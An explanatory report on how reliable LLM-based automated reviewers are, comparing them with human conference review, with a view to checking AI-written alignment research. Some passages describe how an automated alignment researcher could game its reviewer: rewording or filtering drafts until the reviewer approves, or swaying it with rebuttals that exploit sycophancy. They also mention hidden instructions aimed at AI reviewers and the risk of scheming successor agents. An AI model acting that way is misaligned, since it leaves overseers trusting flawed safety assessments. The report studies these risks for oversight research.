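# How far automated review can be trusted to check AI-assisted alignment research

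## How research is reviewed and why alignment research might be reviewed by machine

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI agents now carry out parts of this research and can produce more of it than people have time to read, so researchers increasingly ask other AI systems to check the results. These systems, called automated reviewers, use a language model to read a paper and produce criticisms, scores or an accept-or-reject verdict. Most measurements of automated reviewers come from ordinary machine-learning papers, because that field's conferences publish many of their reviews and decisions, which testers can compare with the machine's.

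### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work through large annual conferences. Most of the evidence comes from four of them: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and the conference of AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). All four use peer review, in which other researchers read the submissions and advise the organisers on which to accept. NeurIPS and ICML each accept about a quarter of submissions.

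The review procedure in the NeurIPS 2026 handbook is fairly typical. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus optional appendices and code. Several reviewers each summarise the paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. They rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state how confident they are. The authors may reply but may not revise the paper. Reviewers then discuss it with the area chair, a senior committee member who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and more senior chairs make the final decision.

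No formula turns scores into decisions. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, the organisers tell area chairs that their judgement about how to combine the reviews largely determines the programme. Decisions still follow the scores closely. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a simple model to 28,476 ICLR papers, using little more than each paper's average score and the spread of its scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time.

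Peer review involves less checking than people may assume. Reviewers do not have to read the appendices. For papers whose main contribution is a proof, NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Acceptance means that a few experts, after a limited reading, found the paper sound and interesting enough to publish.

### Growth in submissions, and what an automated reviewer does

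NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Submissions to ICML doubled in one year, from 12,107 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*) to 24,661 (ICML, 2026).

The number of reviewers has kept pace with submissions, at least by headcount. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021 and, according to the slides of its *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions in 2025. Experienced reviewers are scarcer. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, write that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What’s New in ICML 2026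 Peer Review*, complain of authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that AI tools make this worse.

The simplest automated reviewer is a language model given the text of a paper and an instruction to review it. More elaborate systems can also use tools. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that AAAI ran on all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. The system took each paper as a PDF, and could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It returned a synopsis, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references, but no score or recommendation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their AI reviewers the manuscript with any supplementary files and source code, and asked for at most five criticisms,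 each supported by quotations. Other systems return a score or a verdict, which is easiest to compare with human reviewers' decisions.

### How consistent human reviewers are

That comparison is only as good as the human decisions, and two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much those decisions depend on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

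*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. This time the organisers did not tell the committees that a second copy of the paper existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and on average each rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

A disagreement rate of 23% and a turnover of one half sound like different findings, but they describe the same data. Take 100 papers that one committee accepted. At the experiment's acceptance rate of 22.7%, they come from about 440 submissions. A second committee with the same 440 papers would decide roughly as follows:

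| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts (100) | 49 | 51 |
| First committee rejects (340) | 51 | 289 |

The two committees disagree on 102 of the 440 papers, which is the 23%. That rate looks tolerable mainly because both reject 289 papers. Each committee rejects about half of the papers the other accepts, so acceptance for those papers depends on which committee reviews them. Human review still does better than chance, since a committee that chose at random at the same acceptance rate would keep only about 23 of the 100 papers the other accepted.

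Why so many reversals? Cortes and Lawrence traced them largely to individual opinion. Their model splits each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + how generous this reviewer is in general + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The fitted variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Averaging three such scores and accepting roughly the top quarter leaves many papers near the cutoff, where replacing one reviewer can change the decision. In a simulation with these numbers, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had chosen. The real committees agreed less often, but the difference is within the statistical error of an experiment in which each committee accepted only about forty papers.

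Borderline cases account for part of the 2021 result too. Area chairs had marked which decisions could have gone the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Accepting fewer papers would not have made the committees agree more. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

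These experiments are old for this field, but the rate of disagreement seems not to have changed much. From public scores, Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tried the method on NeurIPS 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

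It is less clear how much of this applies to alignment research, because a conference committee chooses what to feature as well as what to believe. In the 2021 experiment, the organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers under that exception, and in two more cases the committees argued over whether a flaw was fatal. This suggests that few of the 203 splits were about an error that anyone could point to. Most seem to have been about how much a paper mattered or how convincing it was, though there may also have been errors that nobody found. The one-half figure therefore probably overstates how often experts disagree about whether a result is right, and it is little help in estimating how often they catch a wrong one.

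Reviewers can agree with each other and still judge papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but useless. Seven years after the reviews, they found no correlation between scores and citations for accepted papers, but some correlation for rejected ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

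### Alignment research and the proposal to automate it

Some alignment results are much easier to check than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ.

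Research on weak-to-strong generalisation has a clearly defined central measure. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers simulate this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly if trained on the correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between those scores, so the "performance gap recovered" is 75%. Anyone with the code and the test data can recompute this figure.

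In an honesty evaluation, by contrast, researchers put a model in invented situations where lying would benefit it and count how often it lies. Counting the lies is easier than interpreting the result. If the model lies in 1% of cases, it may be honest, it may have recognised a test, or the invented situations may be unlike the ones it will meet in use. A reviewer can therefore confirm the 1% figure and still accept a wrong conclusion about the model's honesty.

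The weak-to-strong experiment has the same problem at a later step, when researchers must judge what 75% on today's models implies for models that outperform people. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem is normal in alignment research. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. The direct test of alignment would be to see whether a deployed model takes a harmful action. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures and argue from them.

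The proposal to hand this work to AI is several years old. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for building AI systems that could speed up alignment research, partly on the expectation that evaluating such research is easier than producing it. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced an OpenAI team whose goal was a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Bowkis and colleagues set out a version of the plan in steps:

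1. Developers start with an AI agent that they have good reason to think is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of the agent work with human researchers on aligning the next, more capable agent.
3. The combined evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming.
4. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which joins the research on its own successor.

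Proponents hope that each step in capability stays small enough for the current agent to handle. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Curve Bends You* that this still seems to be the plan, called it close to the worst one possible, and warned that mistakes would grow as they pass from one agent to the next.

At each round the agents do more of the work and people do less. Early on, people choose the questions and put the safety assessment together themselves. Later, according to Bowkis and colleagues, they are more like a funding body that reads what its grant-holders send in. Their remaining work is largely review, which doesn't automatically speed up with research because a laboratory can't copy its experts as it can its agents. If the agents produce a thousand studies a week and a team can check only ten, it can't rely on the rest unless it lowers its standard or finds help.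 An automated reviewer is the obvious help, since the laboratory can copy it as quickly as it copies the agents.

Mistakes in reviewing safety assessments can also do more harm than mistakes in reviewing conference papers. If NeurIPS accepts a mistaken paper, later work has a chance to correct it, but developers who accept a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

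### Three separate questions about an automated reviewer

The easiest thing to test is whether an automated reviewer agrees with people, because past decisions are plentiful. But raw agreement rates are easy to misread. In the 2021 experiment, the two human committees gave the same verdict on 77% of papers. A "reviewer" that rejected everything unread would also have matched a committee on about 77%, because most papers are rejected. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other committee scores about 67%, while rejecting everything scores 50%. Even a good score doesn't show what the reviewer noticed, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, two reviews can reach the same recommendation while identifying entirely different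 problems.

Testing whether an automated reviewer finds real errors requires knowing what is wrong with a paper, which a record of past decisions doesn't show. At the NeurIPS session on AI in peer review, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University objected to the two usual methods, which are comparing reviews with past scores and asking people to rate them. Shah argued that past scores are subjective and biased, and that people rating reviews tend to reward style over substance. Shah instead proposed deliberately putting errors into papers and checking whether the reviewer finds them. For alignment research, finding errors matters more than agreeing with human reviewers, since a reviewer that copied human judgement perfectly would also miss the errors that humans miss.

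An automated reviewer may find errors in papers written without it in mind, but miss them once authors write to win its approval. NeurIPS bans hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but its handbook describes a grey zone in which authors adjust their wording until a language model responds favourably. Human authors do this by hand, a few papers at a time. An automated alignment researcher could do it without anyone intending it. If developers train the agent on a reviewer's approval, or generate many drafts and keep the ones that pass, the errors that remain will tend to be those the reviewer cannot detect.

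## Agreement with conference decisions

The best-known test of an automated reviewer against past conference decisions comes from work on the AI Scientist, a system that proposes a machine-learning idea, writes and runs the code, writes the paper and then reviews it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They built its last component, the Automated Reviewer, to grade the system's papers in bulk.

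### How the Automated Reviewer works and how it scored

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and handles each paper in four steps:

1. The model receives the paper and NeurIPS's reviewer guidelines, with an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
2. It writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and gives a provisional verdict.
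3. The system repeats this until it has five reviews.
4. The model, now with an instruction to act as area chair, reads the five reviews, looks for a consensus and accepts or rejects the paper.

The five reviews come from one model with one set of instructions, so they differ only by chance. Combining them removes some of the randomness, but not the mistakes that the model makes every time. Even separate AI reviewers agree with one another too much, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers.

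Lu and colleagues ran the reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017–2024 and on a second set from 2025, and compared its verdicts with the conference's. For a human benchmark they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, counting one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other committee against them. The results use these measures:

- **False acceptance rate:** of the papers the conference rejected, the share that the reviewer would accept.
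- **False rejection rate:** of the papers the conference accepted, the share that the reviewer would reject.
- **Balanced accuracy:** 100% minus the average of those two error rates.
- **F1 score:** a number from 0 to 1 that combines two shares, how many of the reviewer's acceptances were right and how many of the accepted papers it found. If the reviewer accepts *a* papers correctly and *b* wrongly, and misses *c* accepted ones, F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).
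- **AUC** (area under the curve): the chance that the reviewer ranks a random accepted paper above a random rejected one. Guessing scores 0.50.

| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
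| False acceptance rate | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| False rejection rate | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The automated reviewer matches the human committee on balanced accuracy. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, concluded that the reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new AI papers. The paper describes it as replicating the collective judgement of human reviewers "with high fidelity". That description is generous for a score of 66%, which means about one wrong verdict in three on an even mix of accepted and rejected papers.

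The Automated Reviewer's F1 score is well above the committee's, and Lu and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. But F1 depends heavily on the share of papers in the sample that the conference accepted. A reviewer that accepted every paper unread would score 0.61 on the 2025 ICLR sample, where the conference accepted 44% of papers, but only 0.42 on the NeurIPS sample, where it accepted 27%. If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on a sample with the NeurIPS acceptance rate, its F1 would drop from 0.67 to about 0.51, close to the committee's 0.49.

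The Automated Reviewer and the second committee differ mainly in their error rates. The second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, but accepted only 17% of those the first had rejected. The Automated Reviewer misses few accepted papers but lets through about half of the rejected ones.

### What the error rates mean for a pile of papers

If 300 of 1,000 papers deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer, at its 2025 error rates, accepts 249 of them (83%) and 364 of the other 700 (52%). A committee with the NeurIPS error rates accepts 144 of the deserving papers and 119 of the others. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with only 100 deserving papers.

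| | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of acceptances that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 good papers: Automated Reviewer | 249 | 364 | 41% |
| 300 good papers: committee | 144 | 119 | 55% |
| 100 good papers: Automated Reviewer | 83 | 468 | 15% |
| 100 good papers: committee | 48 | 153 | 24% |

When good papers are scarce, most of what either reviewer accepts is bad, but the Automated Reviewer accepts more papers and a larger share of them are bad. The lower two rows would apply to a laboratory whose agents produce many studies, few of them sound. An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer would raise the chance that a study is good from 10% to 15%.

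The automated reviewer's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. In the first pile it rejects 387 papers, and 336 of them (87%) are bad, compared with 79% of the committee's rejections. At these settings it would be more useful for filtering out weak papers than for approving strong ones.

"Bad" in this example means only that a conference rejected the paper. Many rejected papers are correct but minor or badly explained, and some accepted ones contain errors that nobody noticed. So 364 is not an estimate of how many wrong results the reviewer would let through.

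### Strictness is partly a setting

The leniency in these figures seems to depend on the reviewer's instructions and on which language model is used. In the team's own trials, a single o4-mini review with the standard instructions had a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 15%. When the team added an instruction to reject in case of doubt, the rates became 18% and 41%. An instruction to accept in case of doubt changed them to 88% and zero. The choice of model mattered as much. Under the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected papers and GPT-4o accepted 3%.

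With the strict instruction, the reviewer's error rates look similar to the NeurIPS committee's, with a slightly lower rate of false rejections. The margins of error are about ten percentage points, so the comparison is rough. The instruction changed which mistakes the reviewer made, but balanced accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%, so the reviewer did not get much better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

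*The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on the project, tested a GPT-4o-based reviewer on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. Its false acceptance rate was 31%, its false rejection rate 39% and its balanced accuracy 65%. A later version of the reviewer uses a newer model and has a much higher false acceptance rate, but its balanced accuracy on 2025 papers is only one percentage point higher.

A developer who uses such a reviewer on safety research can therefore make it strict, and probably should. Even at the strict setting's error rates, though, the reviewer would accept 59 good papers and 162 bad ones from the pile with 100 good papers, so nearly three quarters of the papers it accepts would be bad.

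### Why the human comparison is not like for like

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with human reviewers is inexact, because they tested their automated reviewer on ICLR papers, while the human committees reviewed NeurIPS papers. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and the 2021 NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one that measures how well two committees agree.

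The mismatch probably makes the Automated Reviewer look better compared with humans than it should. Nobody has given the same ICLR papers to a second human committee, but Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, which gives a rough idea of how a second committee would score. If each committee accepted 44% of the papers, as in the 2025 sample, one would score about 75–80% in balanced accuracy against the other. Even if they disagreed on 30%, the score would be about 70%. The Automated Reviewer's 66% on those papers is below both estimates.

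A NeurIPS committee also has to reject most papers, including some that another committee would have accepted. This raises its false rejection rate and lowers its false acceptance rate. The Automated Reviewer had no limit on how many papers it could accept, and would have accepted about two thirds of the 2025 papers.

Lu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the machine's decisions with the committee's, after adjusting both samples to contain equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and found no significant difference. But the human sample had only 412 papers, so the test could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

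Training-data contamination, where a model has trained on the answers to its test, could also affect the results. ICLR posts papers, reviews and decisions publicly on OpenReview, and a model trained on those pages might reproduce a decision from memory instead of judging the paper. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the 2025 papers separately, because ICLR decided on them after the model's training data ended. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 66%, and they concluded that contamination had a minimal effect at most. The fall is within the margins of error, and it could have another cause because the two sets of papers differ in other ways too. The 2025 figure is still the one to rely on.

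### ReviewerToo and the opposite bias

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. Its system matched 81.8% of accept-or-reject decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, and the average human reviewer matched 83.9%. The system runs on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and uses a panel of reviewers instructed to focus on different things, such as theory, experiments or clarity. One agent searches the literature, and another writes a rebuttal on the authors' behalf. A "metareviewer" then checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and decides whether to accept it.

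This comparison favours the human reviewers. Sahu and colleagues measured each paper's own reviewers against the conference's decision, which those reviewers' scores had largely shaped. A reviewer who gives a paper a high score helps to get it accepted, and is then credited with predicting the acceptance.

Two other studies suggest how strong this effect is. In *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026), a rule that accepted papers with high enough scores matched about 91% of ICLR decisions. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) found that ranking ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021 by average reviewer score gives an AUC of about 0.955. An automated reviewer has no such influence on the decision. A fairer human benchmark would come from reviewers whose scores the area chair never saw, and would almost certainly be lower than 83.9%.

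The choice of papers made the test easier for both sides. ICLR 2025 accepted 3,708 papers and made 593 of them (16%) orals or spotlights, its two highest categories. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 but only 300 of the 3,115 ordinary acceptances, called posters, so orals and spotlights made up two thirds of the accepted papers in their test. These should be easier to tell from rejected papers than the typical poster is. *Decoupling Scores and Text* found that even the accuracy of predictions made from human scores fell to about 50% on borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed.

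The 81.8% is also the best result among many versions of the system. Single reviewers matched between 47% and 72% of decisions, and a majority vote of the whole panel matched 75%. A metareviewer that read the three best reviewers' reviews also matched 75%, but this fell to 61% when it read a baseline reviewer's as well, and rose to 81.8% when it read the full panel's. Sahu and colleagues compared all these versions on the same papers, so some of the best version's lead may be luck. They would need to test the versions on new papers to find out how much.

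One side result is more worrying for alignment research. After the individual reviewers read the rebuttal, they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected, and their overall performance fell. The paper's error-rate columns seem to be mislabeled, because the numbers fit the reported accuracies only if they are shares of papers classified correctly. Read that way, they imply that the false acceptance rate rose from about 13% to about 52% for the reviewer that concentrates on experiments, and from about 32% to about 56% for the theory reviewer.

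Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what people tell them. Another AI had written these rebuttals from the manuscript, the reviews and a literature summary, without running new experiments. An automated alignment researcher that could answer its reviewer's objections might persuade the reviewer in the same way, without fixing anything.

### Where agreement holds and where finer ranking fails

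Newer models still broadly agree with conferences. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three of them on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, using a better human benchmark than either earlier study. For each paper, it set aside one human reviewer's score, averaged the others, and measured how far the model's score and the set-aside score were from that average. On a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by about 1.2 points, the human reviewer by about 1.7, GPT-5.5 by about 1.9, and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 2.1.

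Being close to the average doesn't show that a reviewer can tell good papers from bad, however, because a reviewer that gave every paper the same middling score would often be close too. When the study used Claude's scores to predict acceptance, the AUC was 0.71. The Automated Reviewer's was lower, at 0.65 on 2025 papers, though the two were tested on different papers. An AUC of 0.71 still means that, given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude would rank the rejected one at least as high about three times in ten.

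Can the models also tell a very good paper from a merely acceptable one? Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, took 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. They removed any mention of the decision, switched off web search and asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 for one review each. These are the median scores:

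| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none scored orals significantly higher than posters. The human scores did separate orals from posters, but they also helped decide which papers became orals, so this comparison has the same flaw as ReviewerToo's. The distinction may not be very stable either, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on hardly any of their picks for special presentation. That instability may explain the models' failure as much as any weakness in the models does.

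ReviewerToo had similar trouble. Its best version assigned 52.5% of papers to the correct category out of five, ranging from desk rejection to oral. On average, it correctly identified about 32% of the papers in each category, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Gemini's median score for rejected papers was 6 (last row of the table), the same median that the other two models gave to accepted papers. A laboratory that set its acceptance threshold at 6 and then switched from either of them to Gemini could end up with a much laxer reviewer without noticing. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the models criticized missing comparisons with existing methods more often than people did, and the cost of computation less often.

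ICLR supplies most of the evidence so far, so it is worth knowing whether the results hold elsewhere. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested four automated reviewers on about 100 papers each from NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2025. One of the four, LLM-Review, gives no score, so the testers had GPT-4.1 read the reviews from every system and infer a score from the text. They then calculated the correlation between the inferred scores and the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement in a straight-line relationship and 0 is none:

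| | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2025 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review (the testers' own system) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| LLM-Review | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| AgentReview | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Teo and several colleagues work at Sakana AI, so the top two rows come from the same company. The correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the paper's "human" row measure how well GPT-4.1 recovers a reviewer's score from that reviewer's own text, not how well people agree with each other.

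Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores gives a better comparison. With its fitted variances, one reviewer's score would correlate at about 0.57 with the average of three others. By that rough standard, the best two systems come close to a single human reviewer at ICLR and do worse at the other two conferences.

NeurIPS and ICML may be a harder test than ICLR. They publish a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree, and Teo and colleagues think authors agree more readily when the paper came close to acceptance. ICLR also publishes the reviews of its weakest submissions. At all three conferences, the best two systems gave accepted papers higher scores on average than rejected ones, but their scores for rejected papers covered the whole range of the accepted ones. The other two systems gave both groups nearly the same average score, so not every language model's reviews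 agree even broadly with conference decisions.

Weaker systems also tend to overrate the weakest papers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine freely downloadable models on a collection of about 28,000 papers. When given the full text, the models gave average scores of 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while human scores mostly lay between 3 and 7. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had scored 3 or lower, but by at most about one point on papers that people had scored 7 or higher.

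Akella and colleagues interpret this as reasonable accuracy on strong papers, but a model that gives nearly every paper an 8 will look accurate on those that deserve an 8, whether or not it understands them. These models are older and weaker than the ones in the ICLR 2026 studies. Still, giving weak papers high scores is the kind of failure that would do the most harm in safety work, where the reviewer's main job is to stop bad results.

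### Using the reviewer to grade AI-written papers

Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that the AI Scientist wrote with a series of language models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system had more computing power for its experiments. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions of the system to be much more capable.

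The trend may well be real, since newer models are better at coding and at designing experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics suggest. Each point on the chart represents three or six papers. In the computing-power experiment, each point is based on 30 scores from reviewing six papers five times each. Repeated reviews reduce the randomness of the reviewer but add no new papers, so the true uncertainty is larger than the 30 scores imply.

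A bigger problem is that Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer only on accept-or-reject decisions for ICLR submissions, presumably written mostly by people, but then used its scores to compare papers written by AI. Newer models write more fluently and follow the conventions of a conference paper more closely. If that alone raises the score, the curve would climb even if the science did not improve. The reviewer reads only the finished paper, so it would not see a mistake in the code that the text doesn't mention.

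A laboratory could easily measure automated alignment research the same way, by scoring its agents' papers with an automated reviewer and treating a rising score as progress. The score would be ambiguous in the same way, and people would need to check a sample of the papers, including their code and data, to resolve the ambiguity.

Lu and colleagues filtered their system's output by hand and, with the organisers' permission, submitted three AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual instructions, also rated all three below the conference bar. With instructions adjusted for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured.

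That is encouraging, but picking one paper out of three correctly could easily happen by chance. The workshop was also not a demanding test, because it accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three submissions of average quality would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three accepted there.

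## Expert ratings of human and automated reviews

A reviewer can match a conference's decision and still make poor criticisms, so several teams have had the reviews themselves rated. In the most detailed of these studies, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals in the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and could search the web.

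### How the scientists rated a criticism

Each scientist rated papers in a field they knew, and answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If there was the slightest doubt, the answer had to be no.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not worth including?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

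Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top rating for significance and has enough evidence.

For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a paper that used neural networks to calculate wavefunctions, which describe the electrons in a material. It objected that the paper gave its central formula in two ways. The main text multiplied two terms, one for each direction of electron spin, while the algorithm multiplied two identical terms. Kim and colleagues agree that the mismatch was real, so the criticism passes the first question. It should pass the second too, because the formula was the paper's main contribution and readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run. As evidence, GPT-5.2 quoted the equation and the authors' code, and the code allows either version. The expert on this paper was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because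 it takes so long.

Other criticisms fail on an earlier question. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction for it. That criticism fails the first question, so nobody needs to ask the other two. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because research teams at CERN normally keep them internal. Such a criticism can be correct but still fail on significance.

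### How the AI reviewers compared with the best and worst human reviewers

For each paper, the expert also picked the best and the worst of the human reviewers. These are the average ratings per paper:

| | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
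| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human reviewer (p = 0.009). The other two models were about level with the best human, and all three had a higher share than the worst. Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human's. The AI reviewers made up for these errors because their correct criticisms were more often about something important.

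These percentages don't show how many useful criticisms the authors received. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper and told to include only significant issues, while the human reviewers could write as much as they liked. The published counts work out to about 5.0 fully positive criticisms per paper for the best human reviewer, 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for the worst human. The limit may also have raised the AI reviewers' percentages, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms will tend to drop the weakest ones.

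When the experts compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 did less well than its composite score suggests. It matched or beat the best human reviewer in 48.6% of 109 assessments, compared with 32% for Claude and 30% for Gemini. In about a quarter of the assessments, GPT-5.2 was worse than the worst human. The rating sheets labelled the AI reviews as AI, which could have biased the experts for or against them.

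The correctness ratings are less reliable than they look. On 27 papers, a second expert rated the same criticisms, and the two experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues use a statistic that counts this as almost perfect agreement. But experts rated about 88% of all criticisms correct, so two experts would agree on most of them by chance. The published agreement statistics imply that when one expert marked an AI criticism incorrect, the second did the same only about half the time, and only about one time in five for human reviewers' criticisms. Random disagreement would tend to shrink a gap between reviewers rather than create one, so the AI reviewers probably do make more mistakes than the best human, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

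### What the AI reviewers added and what they missed

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had. Many of these were useful additions, since experts rated 82% of them correct and 48% fully positive. They were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the criticisms human reviewers also made.

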